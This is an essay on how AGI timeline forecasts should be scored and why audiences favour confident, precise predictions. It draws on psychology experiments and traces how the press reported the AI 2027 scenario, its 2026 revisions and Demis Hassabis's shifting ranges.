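Calibration means that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, so one event can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, that will be consistent with both a 90% forecast and a 10% forecast. Scoring the same forecast at six deadlines doesn't help much, because one arrival date determines all six outcomes.

Brier checked calibration on a series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain less than a 20% chance, it rained 7% of the time, and when they gave it 80% or more, it rained only half the time. They could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. Detecting this kind of error takes a fair number of forecasts. Even if the events a forecaster rates at 70% really do have a 70% chance of happening, the share that happen will typically differ from 70% by about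 14 points over ten independent questions, and by about 5 points over a hundred. Brier also warned that good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated, but their forecasts don't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

AGI will arrive at most once under any one definition, so forecasters have to build a track record on other questions. One reader asked the AI Futures Project whether anyone could test its model before the Automated Coder arrived or 2031 ended, and requested smaller milestones, with each named forecaster's predictions recorded next to what happened. Questions about next year's benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue or the share of research work done by AI would work, provided the forecasters write down the resolution criteria in advance.

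How much an intermediate result should move an AGI forecast depends on how much more likely that result is under one view than another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI progress is on a fast course that leads to AGI by 2030. They think AI systems have an 80% chance of reaching a certain milestone in 2027 on the fast course and a 30% chance otherwise. If AI systems reach it, the probability of the fast course rises to 64%. If they don't, it falls to 16%. Each result has a 50% chance, so the updated probabilities average to the original 40%, as they must. If the forecaster had thought the milestone equally likely on both courses, the result would have added to their calibration record but given them no evidence about AGI.

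Twenty intermediate questions may also provide far fewer than twenty independent tests, because one surprise can affect many answers. If a new training method makes AI better at everything, a forecaster who didn't expect it will be wrong about coding, mathematics and revenue in the same year. Questions that span several years and depend on different causes, such as chip supply, regulation and customer demand, are a better test of the forecaster's judgment. Two people can still agree on every intermediate question but give AGI dates twenty years apart, because they disagree about what happens after the last milestone.

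## Experiments on why people prefer precise and confident predictions

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, but few readers score forecasts. They mostly decide whom to believe when a forecast is published, before anyone can know the outcome. Psychologists have studied how people make that choice, usually by asking students or online volunteers to compare advice about stocks, quiz questions or sports results.

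### Confident advisers

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser gave the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. According to a Wake Forest University press release about the work, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and were right about the same number of them, yet two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

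This can be a poor choice. Suppose both advisers name the right direction for 16 of the 24 stocks, one always with 70% confidence and the other always with 95%. The cautious adviser gets a Brier score of 0.22 and the confident one gets 0.30, where lower is better. Someone who knew nothing about stocks and said 50% every time would beat the confident adviser with a score of 0.25. Anyone who counted the misses could spot the problem, because an adviser who is right 95% of the time should miss about one stock in 24, and this one missed eight.

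Price and Stone's students seem not to have counted how often each adviser was right. They thought the overconfident adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they also thought that adviser had been right more often. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. The third experiment also suggested that students who enjoy thinking hard were more drawn to the overconfident adviser, so laziness may not explain the preference.

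In *Why Is p = .90 Better Than p = .70?* (2001), Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen argued that people want definitive predictions, and so favor probabilities near certainty, which they can treat as a yes or no when deciding what to do.

This preference is partly sensible. If two forecasters are both well calibrated, the one who can say 90% knows more than the one who can only say 70%, and has a better expected Brier score (0.09 rather than 0.21). But anyone can say 90%, and checking whether that confidence is justified takes a series of outcomes. The invented forecaster in the earlier example gave a 55% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, which leaves a reader unsure whether to expect it. A rival who says 95% gives the reader an answer they can use immediately, but they can't check it against past cases because AGI has never arrived before.

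### Exact numbers and narrow ranges

People also take exact numbers as a sign of confidence. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested this in two studies published in 2014, which Wray Herbert described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In the first, volunteers judged how confident other people were from the answers those people had supposedly given to geography questions. They rated people who gave answers like 20.85 miles as more confident than those who gave answers like 21. The second study used a game modeled on *The Price Is Right*, in which an audience suggested prices for items. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 paid participants chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred people who had suggested prices like $63 to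 people who had suggested $60.

Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that consumers consider an estimate more precise, and trust it more, when the same length of time is given in finer units, such as days instead of years. They attribute this to listeners expecting a cooperative speaker to be only as exact as the speaker's knowledge allows, and so assuming that someone who counts in days has a reason to. The choice of unit had no effect when listeners had reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty.

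Zhang and Schwarz (2013) used the same idea to explain anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. Earlier researchers had found that exact numbers shift estimates more than round ones. Zhang and Schwarz argued that this difference occurs only when people think the number comes from a cooperative human speaker.

An honest forecaster can give an AGI date that is more exact than their knowledge. The invented forecaster's median fell in June 2030 only because the calculation spread nine percentage points evenly over that year. A reader who sees "June 2030" may well assume that the forecaster had a reason to pick June.

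For everyday quantities, precision is a fairly good sign of accuracy. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people made estimates under uncertainty, the more precise ones tended to be more accurate. Precision also gave information about accuracy that the estimators' own confidence ratings did not. Someone who says that a trip takes forty-nine minutes, for example, has probably timed it. Two experiments in *Context, precision, and social perception* showed that what listeners infer about a speaker who gives an exact figure instead of an approximate one depends on the situation. An exact AGI date might therefore impress readers of a technical report and put off readers of a newspaper column, or the reverse.

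Readers also like narrow answers because they are more informative. In one of the three studies in Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". After being told that the correct answer was 159, about 90% said "140 to 150" was the better estimate, although only the wider range included the correct answer.

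Yaniv and Foster modeled such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In their model, each estimate has a penalty of |t − m|/g + α ln g, and people prefer the estimate with the lower penalty. Here t is the true value, m is the middle of the range, g is its width, and α measures how much the person values a narrow range. The first term is the error relative to the estimate's stated precision, and the second penalizes width. For the United Nations question, the narrow range has a penalty of 1.4 + 2.3α and the wide one 0.06 + 5.5α. In the model, anyone whose α is above about 0.4 prefers the narrow range.

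If the formula also holds for AGI dates, which is a large assumption, people would sometimes prefer a wrong forecast to a correct one. For example, one forecaster might say "during 2027" and another "between 2027 and 2046". If α = 1 and AGI arrives in the middle of 2029, their penalties are 2.0 and 3.4, so people would prefer the first forecaster, who was wrong. If it arrives in the middle of 2032, the penalties are 5.0 and 3.2, so people would prefer the second, who was right. The preference switches once the single-year forecast misses by a little over three years.

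People can give narrow answers without being overconfident. Mandelkern and a co-author argue that people who answer under uncertainty are often guessing, and that a good guess is broad enough to have a fair chance of being right but narrow enough to be worth giving. If an interviewer presses an AI researcher to name a year for AGI, the researcher might guess "2028" while giving it only a 10% chance. On this view the researcher has made no error, but a reader would be wrong to take the guess for a firm belief.

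### Detailed stories

A detailed prediction can seem more likely than a simpler one, even though each added detail is another way for it to be wrong. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). People commit it when they judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone.

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would completely suspend relations, also in 1983. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because the second scenario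 includes the suspension. But the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%. Both averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high figures.

The gap was smaller in a second pair of questions. The analysts put the chance of a 30% drop in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of both a dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% drop in consumption at 0.36%. In both pairs, the added event suggests a cause for the other event. People find it hard to imagine why two governments would suddenly break off relations, but an invasion would explain it.

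Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. A charitable explanation of the result is that the analysts who saw only the suspension hadn't thought of an invasion that might lead to it. A detailed scenario can likewise help readers by showing them a route to AGI that they had overlooked. But someone who learns of a new route should raise their probability of AGI by at least as much as their probability of AGI by that route. Readers of a dated story like *AI 2027* go wrong only if they end up thinking the whole story is more likely than its ending.

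Tversky and Kahneman also found a wording that makes the error less common. They asked people what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, even though everyone in it also belongs to the first. When the question described 100 men and asked how many fell into each group, only 25% made this error. An interviewer could similarly ask an expert to picture 100 possible futures and estimate in how many AGI arrives by 2030, and in how many AI automates coding in 2027 and AGI then arrives by 2030.

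### Kinds of uncertainty that people accept

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons argue that forecasters can admit uncertainty without losing their audience. They report 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", as earlier research would suggest, but they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range, a numerical probability, or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between an adviser who gave uncertain advice and one who gave certain advice, they more often picked the uncertain one.

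An adviser who says "I'm not sure" is describing their own knowledge, while one who says "there's a 60% chance" is describing the event, and can do so quite firmly. This difference may reconcile Gaertig and Simmons's results with Price and Stone's results on stocks. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities, so both seemed competent, and the students tended to prefer the bolder one. Gaertig and Simmons's participants could see that nobody can be certain about such events, and may have distrusted an adviser who claimed to be.

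Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested whether people are more likely to follow numerical advice when it includes a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people predicted sports results, other people's survey answers or deaths from Covid-19, then saw an adviser's best guess with or without an interval. In all but one study, people who saw the interval were more likely to follow the advice, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

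This seems to conflict with Yaniv and Foster, whose participants disliked a wide range, but those participants were given only the range. Gaertig and Simmons added a range to a best guess, so their participants still had the precise answer. The invented forecaster might therefore do better with "2030, and probably between 2028 and 2036" than with "between 2028 and 2036". The advisers' intervals in these studies were reasonably narrow, though, and readers may not find it helpful to add a range as wide as Toby Ord's, which spans nearly a century.

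*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers noticed when a figure came with a statement of uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The figures concerned topics such as immigration and global warming, which official bodies and scientists measure, so readers may have trusted these sources more than they would trust someone predicting when AGI will be invented.

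### What confident advisers lose when they are wrong

Confidence stops making people more credible once others see their errors. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested this with mock testimony in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007). An error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken point. After an error, a less confident witness could seem more believable than a confident one.

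Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun got a similar result for advisers in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013). Participants who could see an adviser's accuracy gave low ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. In a second study, participants either had no information about accuracy or had to pay for it, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser sounded more confident.

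Readers may have to wait years to learn whether an AGI forecast was accurate. Someone who says in December 2026 that AGI has a 95% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 can get attention for nine years before the deadline passes. A colleague who says 50% gets less attention now, and any credit due for caution comes only in 2036, when many of the original readers will have forgotten both forecasts.

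By 2036, the confident forecaster may also have replaced the date several times. If each year's new forecast is about nine years ahead, the latest predicted date never arrives. The changing date alone doesn't show that the forecaster was bluffing, since a consistent forecaster's date can also get later every year. In an experiment, the researchers announce the right answer, but AGI has no agreed test, so a forecaster may deny having been wrong.

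The delay is much shorter for the nearest dates. A prediction of AGI by the end of 2027 can be checked in about thirteen months, so a forecaster who is nearly certain of it now risks being visibly wrong then. If forecasters respond to that risk, they should be more careful about 2027 than about 2035. Van Zant (2021) gives some reason to doubt that they respond much. He found that advisers showed more overconfidence than people who made the same judgments in private, mainly because they wanted to look competent, and that they continued even after recipients punished them for it.

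The wording of a forecast can still affect how people judge it after the deadline. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* reports seven experiments in which participants judged a prediction more accurate if it named the outcome that happened than if it gave the same odds by naming the other outcome. For example, "a 40% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027" and "a 60% chance that it doesn't" are the same forecast and get the same Brier score. If 2027 ends without AGI, readers will probably think better of a forecaster who used the second wording.

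Whether forecasters express a low probability in words or numbers can also affect their credibility. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* found that when an event happened after being called improbable, forecasters who had used a number kept more credibility than those who had used words. When the event didn't happen, those who had used words were seen as more credible. The format made no difference for high probabilities. So if AGI does arrive in 2027, the invented forecaster will probably keep more credibility for having written "18%" instead of "unlikely".

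### Experiments that change the arrival date

Unlike the studies above, a survey by the political scientists Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested how people react to a date for advanced AI. In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted advances in machine learning and robotics that could replace workers in many jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third, while the control group got no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry, and said whether they supported policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

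Shorter timelines did not generally increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies, according to Menon and Zhang's abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Combined, the three groups that read a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that when the groups were taken separately, only the one that read 2060 was significantly more worried about job loss than the control group. The researchers suggested that people may have found 2060 more believable than an imminent date. The university's press office wrote that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with that result. With three dates and several questions, one significant difference may also be due to chance.

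The survey was large enough to detect a big effect but not a small one. If the groups were equal, each had 610 people. When opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, comparing two groups of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 percentage points, and less than a 20% chance of detecting one of 3 points. Menon and Zhang's result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a nearer date greatly changes public opinion, but much weaker evidence against a slight shift.

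The respondents also barely changed their own estimates of when the job losses would come, so the experiment can't show much about how someone who believed the 2026 date would react. It measured worry and policy support, not attention. A near date might make many people click on an article even if it persuades almost nobody, but the survey would miss that effect because respondents had no choice about what they read.

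Some expert estimates do change people's beliefs about AI. In an experiment in the United States and Japan reported by Indeed Hiring Lab, one group read that generative AI would replace 14% of current jobs, and another read 47%. Respondents in both countries revised their beliefs about job replacement, and by more for periods further ahead. This is consistent with people deferring to experts about the distant future but trusting their own view of the next few years, which could also explain Menon and Zhang's result for 2060. However, the experiment varied the share of jobs replaced, not the dates.

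In another experiment, summarized in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, more than 10,000 people read about different types of harm from AI. Accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, but people worried more about present problems such as bias and disinformation. A date of 2027 might make a catastrophe feel more like a present problem, but Menon and Zhang's results give little support for that.

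*Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026), a registered experiment on beliefs about AI progress and decisions about what to learn, may provide more evidence. It is planned to end on 30 September 2026. The research team is keeping the design confidential so that participants don't learn about it, and the registration doesn't show whether the stated arrival date varies.

### From two advisers to a news story

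Random assignment lets researchers conclude that a change in the advice caused a change in the response. If two randomly assigned groups see the same suggested prices, except that one group's are rounded, the rounding almost certainly caused the difference in their responses. This method works well for small tasks where researchers know the right answer, or soon will, and can hold everything else fixed.

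People see forecasts in the news under different conditions from those in these experiments. Price and Stone's students compared two advisers, who were given equal space, and had no other information. A newspaper reader usually sees one forecaster, whom a reporter chose from dozens, and may already know that this person runs an AI company and has something to sell. Zhang and Schwarz's results suggest that suspicion about a forecaster's motives can cancel the advantage of an exact number. The experiment on the BBC website came closest to ordinary reading, but it measured whether people trusted a figure, not whether they passed it on.

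Small preferences for confident forecasts could compound. Suppose a reporter is twice as likely to quote a confident forecast as a hedged one, an editor is then twice as likely to put it in a headline, and a reader is then twice as likely to share it. If the two kinds start out equally common, eight of every nine forecasts that readers share will be confident. Price and Stone's students showed roughly this twofold preference, but they were choosing whom to hire, and no experiment described here followed a forecast through even two of these stages. Reporters and editors may also behave differently from students, since some have covered AI for years and remember earlier predicted dates that passed.

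## How the press and the public received dated forecasts in 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* is an unusually well-documented case of a dated forecast reaching reporters, editors and readers. Its authors have since explained how they chose the title, what each of them believed at publication, and what they think newspapers got wrong.

### How 2027 got into the title and stayed there

The team began writing in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027, and set the story in that year. Lifland's median was then 2038. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 in February 2025, and Lifland's had fallen to 2031 by April, when the scenario was published. The team kept the scenario's dates, although both men by then thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive after 2027.

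Kokotajlo later said the team had considered pushing the whole story back by a year, but decided against it because the rewriting would have taken a lot of time without changing the story's implications. He said they would have rewritten it if their modeling had made 2027 look implausible. Scott Alexander, the blogger who turned the team's drafts into a more engaging story, gave a similar account in *Introducing AI 2027*, his Astral Codex Ten post announcing the scenario. He wrote that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and that it "would be annoying to change".

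The team held a survey to choose the title. One member later reported ranking "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third, and thought in hindsight that only the third would have been better than "AI 2027". Kokotajlo remembered originally preferring "What 2027 Looks Like", because he saw the project as the sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like", a set of predictions he had published in 2021. Discussions then convinced him that the title should be short and contain "27". Every title the team has mentioned had the year in it except "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which appeared in the survey with a web address that included 2027.

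Kokotajlo and colleagues gave readers inconsistent guidance on how to interpret the date. On the scenario's front page, they called it their "best guess". Alexander subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning that he expected slower progress in about four out of five possible futures. Kokotajlo's median, which was later than 2027, was in the first footnote. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note to the front page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

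### How far the scenario reached

There is no reliable count of the scenario's readers. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said that something like a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Her figure is rough, and some of those visitors may have left within seconds. It also leaves out anyone who only watched the 80,000 Hours video about the scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the response was larger than he had expected, at around his 90th percentile, which means he had given a response that large roughly a one in ten chance.

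Some prominent people took notice of *AI 2027*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, recommended the scenario in a quotation on its front page, while adding that nobody has a crystal ball. The official most often linked to it is JD Vance, the American vice president. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Vance had appeared to refer to it in an interview the previous May about the AI race with China. Two Romanian outlets based articles on the Guardian's report. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* kept the qualification "appeared", but HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026) stated as fact that Vance had referred to the scenario. Neither version shows that the scenario changed anything he did.

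### The January 2026 corrections

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model online, with dates that depended on the input values chosen. In early January, the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo and his coauthors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and that the new date for superintelligence was 2034. The Irish Examiner reprinted the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Other outlets ran their own versions, including The Independent, which announced a revised "doom timeline" in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

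The AI Futures Project answered with a post that sorted the errors by type and named the newspapers responsible:

| Error | Outlets named by the authors |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old most likely year with the new model's output at median settings | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new medians | Washington Post |
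| Treating the website's default dates as Kokotajlo's | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

The team showed visitors Lifland's settings by default because he was the model's first author, and disclosed this in a note at the top left of the page. Lifland told AXRP that journalists attributed the dates to Kokotajlo anyway, probably because Kokotajlo is better known.

The reported delay from 2027 to 2034 therefore began with Kokotajlo's most likely year and ended with the result of running a model on Lifland's median settings. It wasn't even Lifland's own forecast, since he adjusts the model's results for things he thinks it leaves out, and he later said his median for superintelligence was probably 2036. Comparing each forecast with its own earlier version gives much smaller changes:

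| Forecast for AGI | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |

The forecasts had moved later, so the press was right to report a delay, but it exaggerated the size of the delay and made it seem as if the forecasters had ruled out AGI by the end of 2027. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, he thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by then.

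The authors admitted that the old and new dates were hard to compare because they hadn't prominently reported their old medians or their new most likely year. They switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and published a history of both men's medians. Kokotajlo's had fallen from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, so the "delay" reversed only a small part of his earlier shift toward nearer dates.

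Inc made a further mistake, which the authors didn't list, when it reported in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027, and in only one of the two endings does it kill nearly everyone, in 2030. Lifland told AXRP that the team had included a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them seem more certain than they were.

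The Guardian's reporting was more careful than some of the articles based on it. Bulgaria's Dnes.bg, in *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* ("Destruction of humanity by artificial intelligence is postponed"), kept the Guardian's statement that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors expected a later date. It also quoted Kokotajlo's post on X, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", which contradicts the idea that the forecast moved straight from 2027 to 2034. Croatia's tportal included the same quotation in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*. Both cut the quotation before his current answer, "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

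The dates changed again as other outlets retold the story. Antena 3 reported the scenario's extinction date, mid-2030, as the mid-2030s. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) called the forecast a deadline and gave the new date as 2030 in the line under the headline.

The story was still circulating on 12 October 2026, when Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. Neither year had been his median for AGI at the time the article claimed. The article was also out of date, because his forecasts had since moved earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project had reported that his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had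 described their timelines as slightly shorter again. Readers who trusted the October headline would have been badly prepared for what the group published four weeks later.

### The argument over the title

Some people who worry as much about AI as the authors do objected to the title. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for more than two decades, wrote in a forum discussion that the authors were sacrificing their credibility from 2027 onward for a short-term gain at the expense of more cooperative people. He compared trading timelines to trading astrological signs. He had not objected before publication because he expected that to have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky accepted that staying silent might have been a mistake.

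Another commenter in the discussion felt that the title exploited hype, but wasn't sure why it seemed wrong. The forecast may have been overconfident, or such a detailed story may have made the events feel more real without providing enough information to justify it. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, criticized the scenario as a whole. According to HotNews.ro, he called it a work of fiction and its conclusions science-fiction nonsense.

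One commenter defended the title "AI 2027" as a neat summary of the scenario and argued that no alternative would have attracted as much attention. Another pointed out that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have described the contents badly, because only about seven paragraphs deal with what superintelligence is like and most of the text is about how and when it arrives. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, also supported the title because he thought people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly, so that others can treat the problem as urgent and correct them if nothing happens.

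The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought the timelines in "AI 2027" were too aggressive, but told Kokotajlo not to worry much about the title. He argued that if AI progress by the end of 2027 is dramatic enough that nobody still thinks of AI as a normal technology, few people will care that the date was slightly early. If it isn't, he argued, titling it "AI 2029" wouldn't have saved the authors' reputation either.

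Barak's argument is stronger for readers who judge the scenario by the general course of events than for those who see the year as the main claim, and Lifland's experience suggests that many readers saw it the second way. He told AXRP that the name contributed to people focusing on the timing more than the team expected, and that some readers were annoyed to find that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. He was still pleased overall, because he thought many people had come to see that AGI could arrive quickly.

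The January headlines also show that some of the damage to the authors' credibility came early. Yudkowsky expected it when 2027 arrived, but reporters treated the authors as having retracted a prediction almost two years before the end of that year. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described them as "backpedaling". Had the title matched Kokotajlo's median at publication, the same change would have been from 2028 to 2030, and a reporter could still have called it a delay. The mismatch between the title and the median made the delay look larger because reporters could count from 2027.

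### "In 2027 after all"

The AI Futures Project again put 2027 in a headline on 10 November 2026, when it published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI far faster than people could on their own. "After all" suggests that the group had predicted 2027 and then withdrawn the prediction, which is roughly the account it had called wrong in January.

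The headline is also firmer than the forecast below it, which includes a condition about a slowdown and gives a 35–65% range for AGI before 2028. Newspapers had removed the forecasters' qualifications in January, but this time Lifland and colleagues left them out of their own title. They also warned that they were publishing quickly because of the urgency and might have made modeling errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

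Mother Jones opened its report with three quotations. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all, and that he was scared, sad and angry. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

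These three warnings are less independent than they may appear. Cotra works for METR, whose report on Anthropic was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project's new forecast. Christiano is married to Cotra, as Mother Jones mentions, and gave his new predictions during the days of discussion that followed the report. If METR overestimated the speed of progress at Anthropic, all three would probably have reason to revise their views.

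Mother Jones gave the doubters a good deal of space, reporting that Anthropic had redacted the most important data from METR's report and that OpenAI had found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. However, the article quoted Kokotajlo's "2027 after all" without the 35–65% probability the forecasters gave that outcome or the condition about a slowdown.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published in thezvi, Mowshowitz collected reactions from people who follow AI closely. He thought the authors had moved in the right direction, but complained that the companies' own statements should have moved them months earlier. Lifland had posted that his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had jumped from about 2030 to 2027, and that he feared humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Several replies were about what no longer being in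 control meant. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon found the phrase confusing, because some people use it as a euphemism for human extinction and others use it to mean a gradual loss of influence. Lifland had given a precise period for an event that readers understood in quite different ways.

A blog post shows how the date could spread further. In November 2026, the anonymous blogger therandomarchivist noted in a post titled *2027* that several leading forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The blogger asked one AI system to calculate when AI would begin building smarter versions of itself, and another to check the answer. The result was more conservative than the blogger's own view, but the blogger still predicted that fully autonomous self-improvement would start in 2027, adding "I'm probably wrong." One post can't show how the public reacted, and the documented reactions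 to the update come mostly from people who were already following AI.

### Demis Hassabis's changing ranges

Executives of AI companies receive at least as much coverage as independent forecasters, and they often give a range of years. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gave several between late 2025 and October 2026. This table combines the figures in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) with one from a Wall Street Journal profile, which Free Press Journal (2026) summarized:

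| When he said it | Stated date or range | Approximate calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | end of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| Earlier in 2026 | 3 to 5 years | 2029 to 2031 |
| May 2026 | around 2030, or possibly sooner | |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

In ten months, the near end of Hassabis's forecast range for AGI moved about two years earlier and the far end about six. He said he was "updating nearer and nearer". Free Press Journal notes that other outlets cite longer ranges from early 2026, so the exact sequence of his forecasts is in dispute, but the overall direction is clear.

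The range also shrank from five years to one. If the ranges expressed his confidence, this would be a bigger change than the move to earlier dates, but Hassabis gave no probability with any of them. "Two to three years" could mean that he is nearly certain AGI will arrive between late 2028 and late 2029, or that this is his best guess and he would not be surprised by 2035. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the statement without choosing between these readings. Tom's Guide used the near end of the range in its headline, writing that AGI could arrive "by 2028".

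His definition is also demanding. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. To test for it, he has proposed training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. His forecast of 2028 or 2029 therefore doesn't conflict with the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027, which is for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

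According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis also acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. The report paraphrases the remark and links it to an interview he gave Axios after a Google conference in May, five months before he gave his latest range. The remark is good evidence that he thinks about how his words will affect policy, but it isn't evidence that he gave dates he didn't believe, since someone who sincerely expects AGI soon would also want governments to prepare.

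### What people gain from stating a date

Hassabis's remark, which is about influencing governments, is the most direct evidence here of an executive's aims. Voss quotes a less generous explanation from Marcus, who dismisses claims of imminent AGI as "marketing" by people who don't know what the term originally meant or have deliberately made it easier to satisfy. A near date may well help a company raise money or recruit staff, but neither remark shows that it does.

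Executives can also make missing a date less damaging by describing it as a goal. In October 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and might completely fail to meet it. HotNews.ro included this in its article about Kokotajlo's forecast, so readers saw a company's target alongside a prediction.

Campaigners and independent forecasters use dates to make a risk feel urgent and to invite disagreement, and *AI 2027* was open about both aims. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right, and they offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They also cited predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI would arrive within five years, which lent their own scenario credibility. In November 2026, the group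 followed its new forecast immediately with a call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement.

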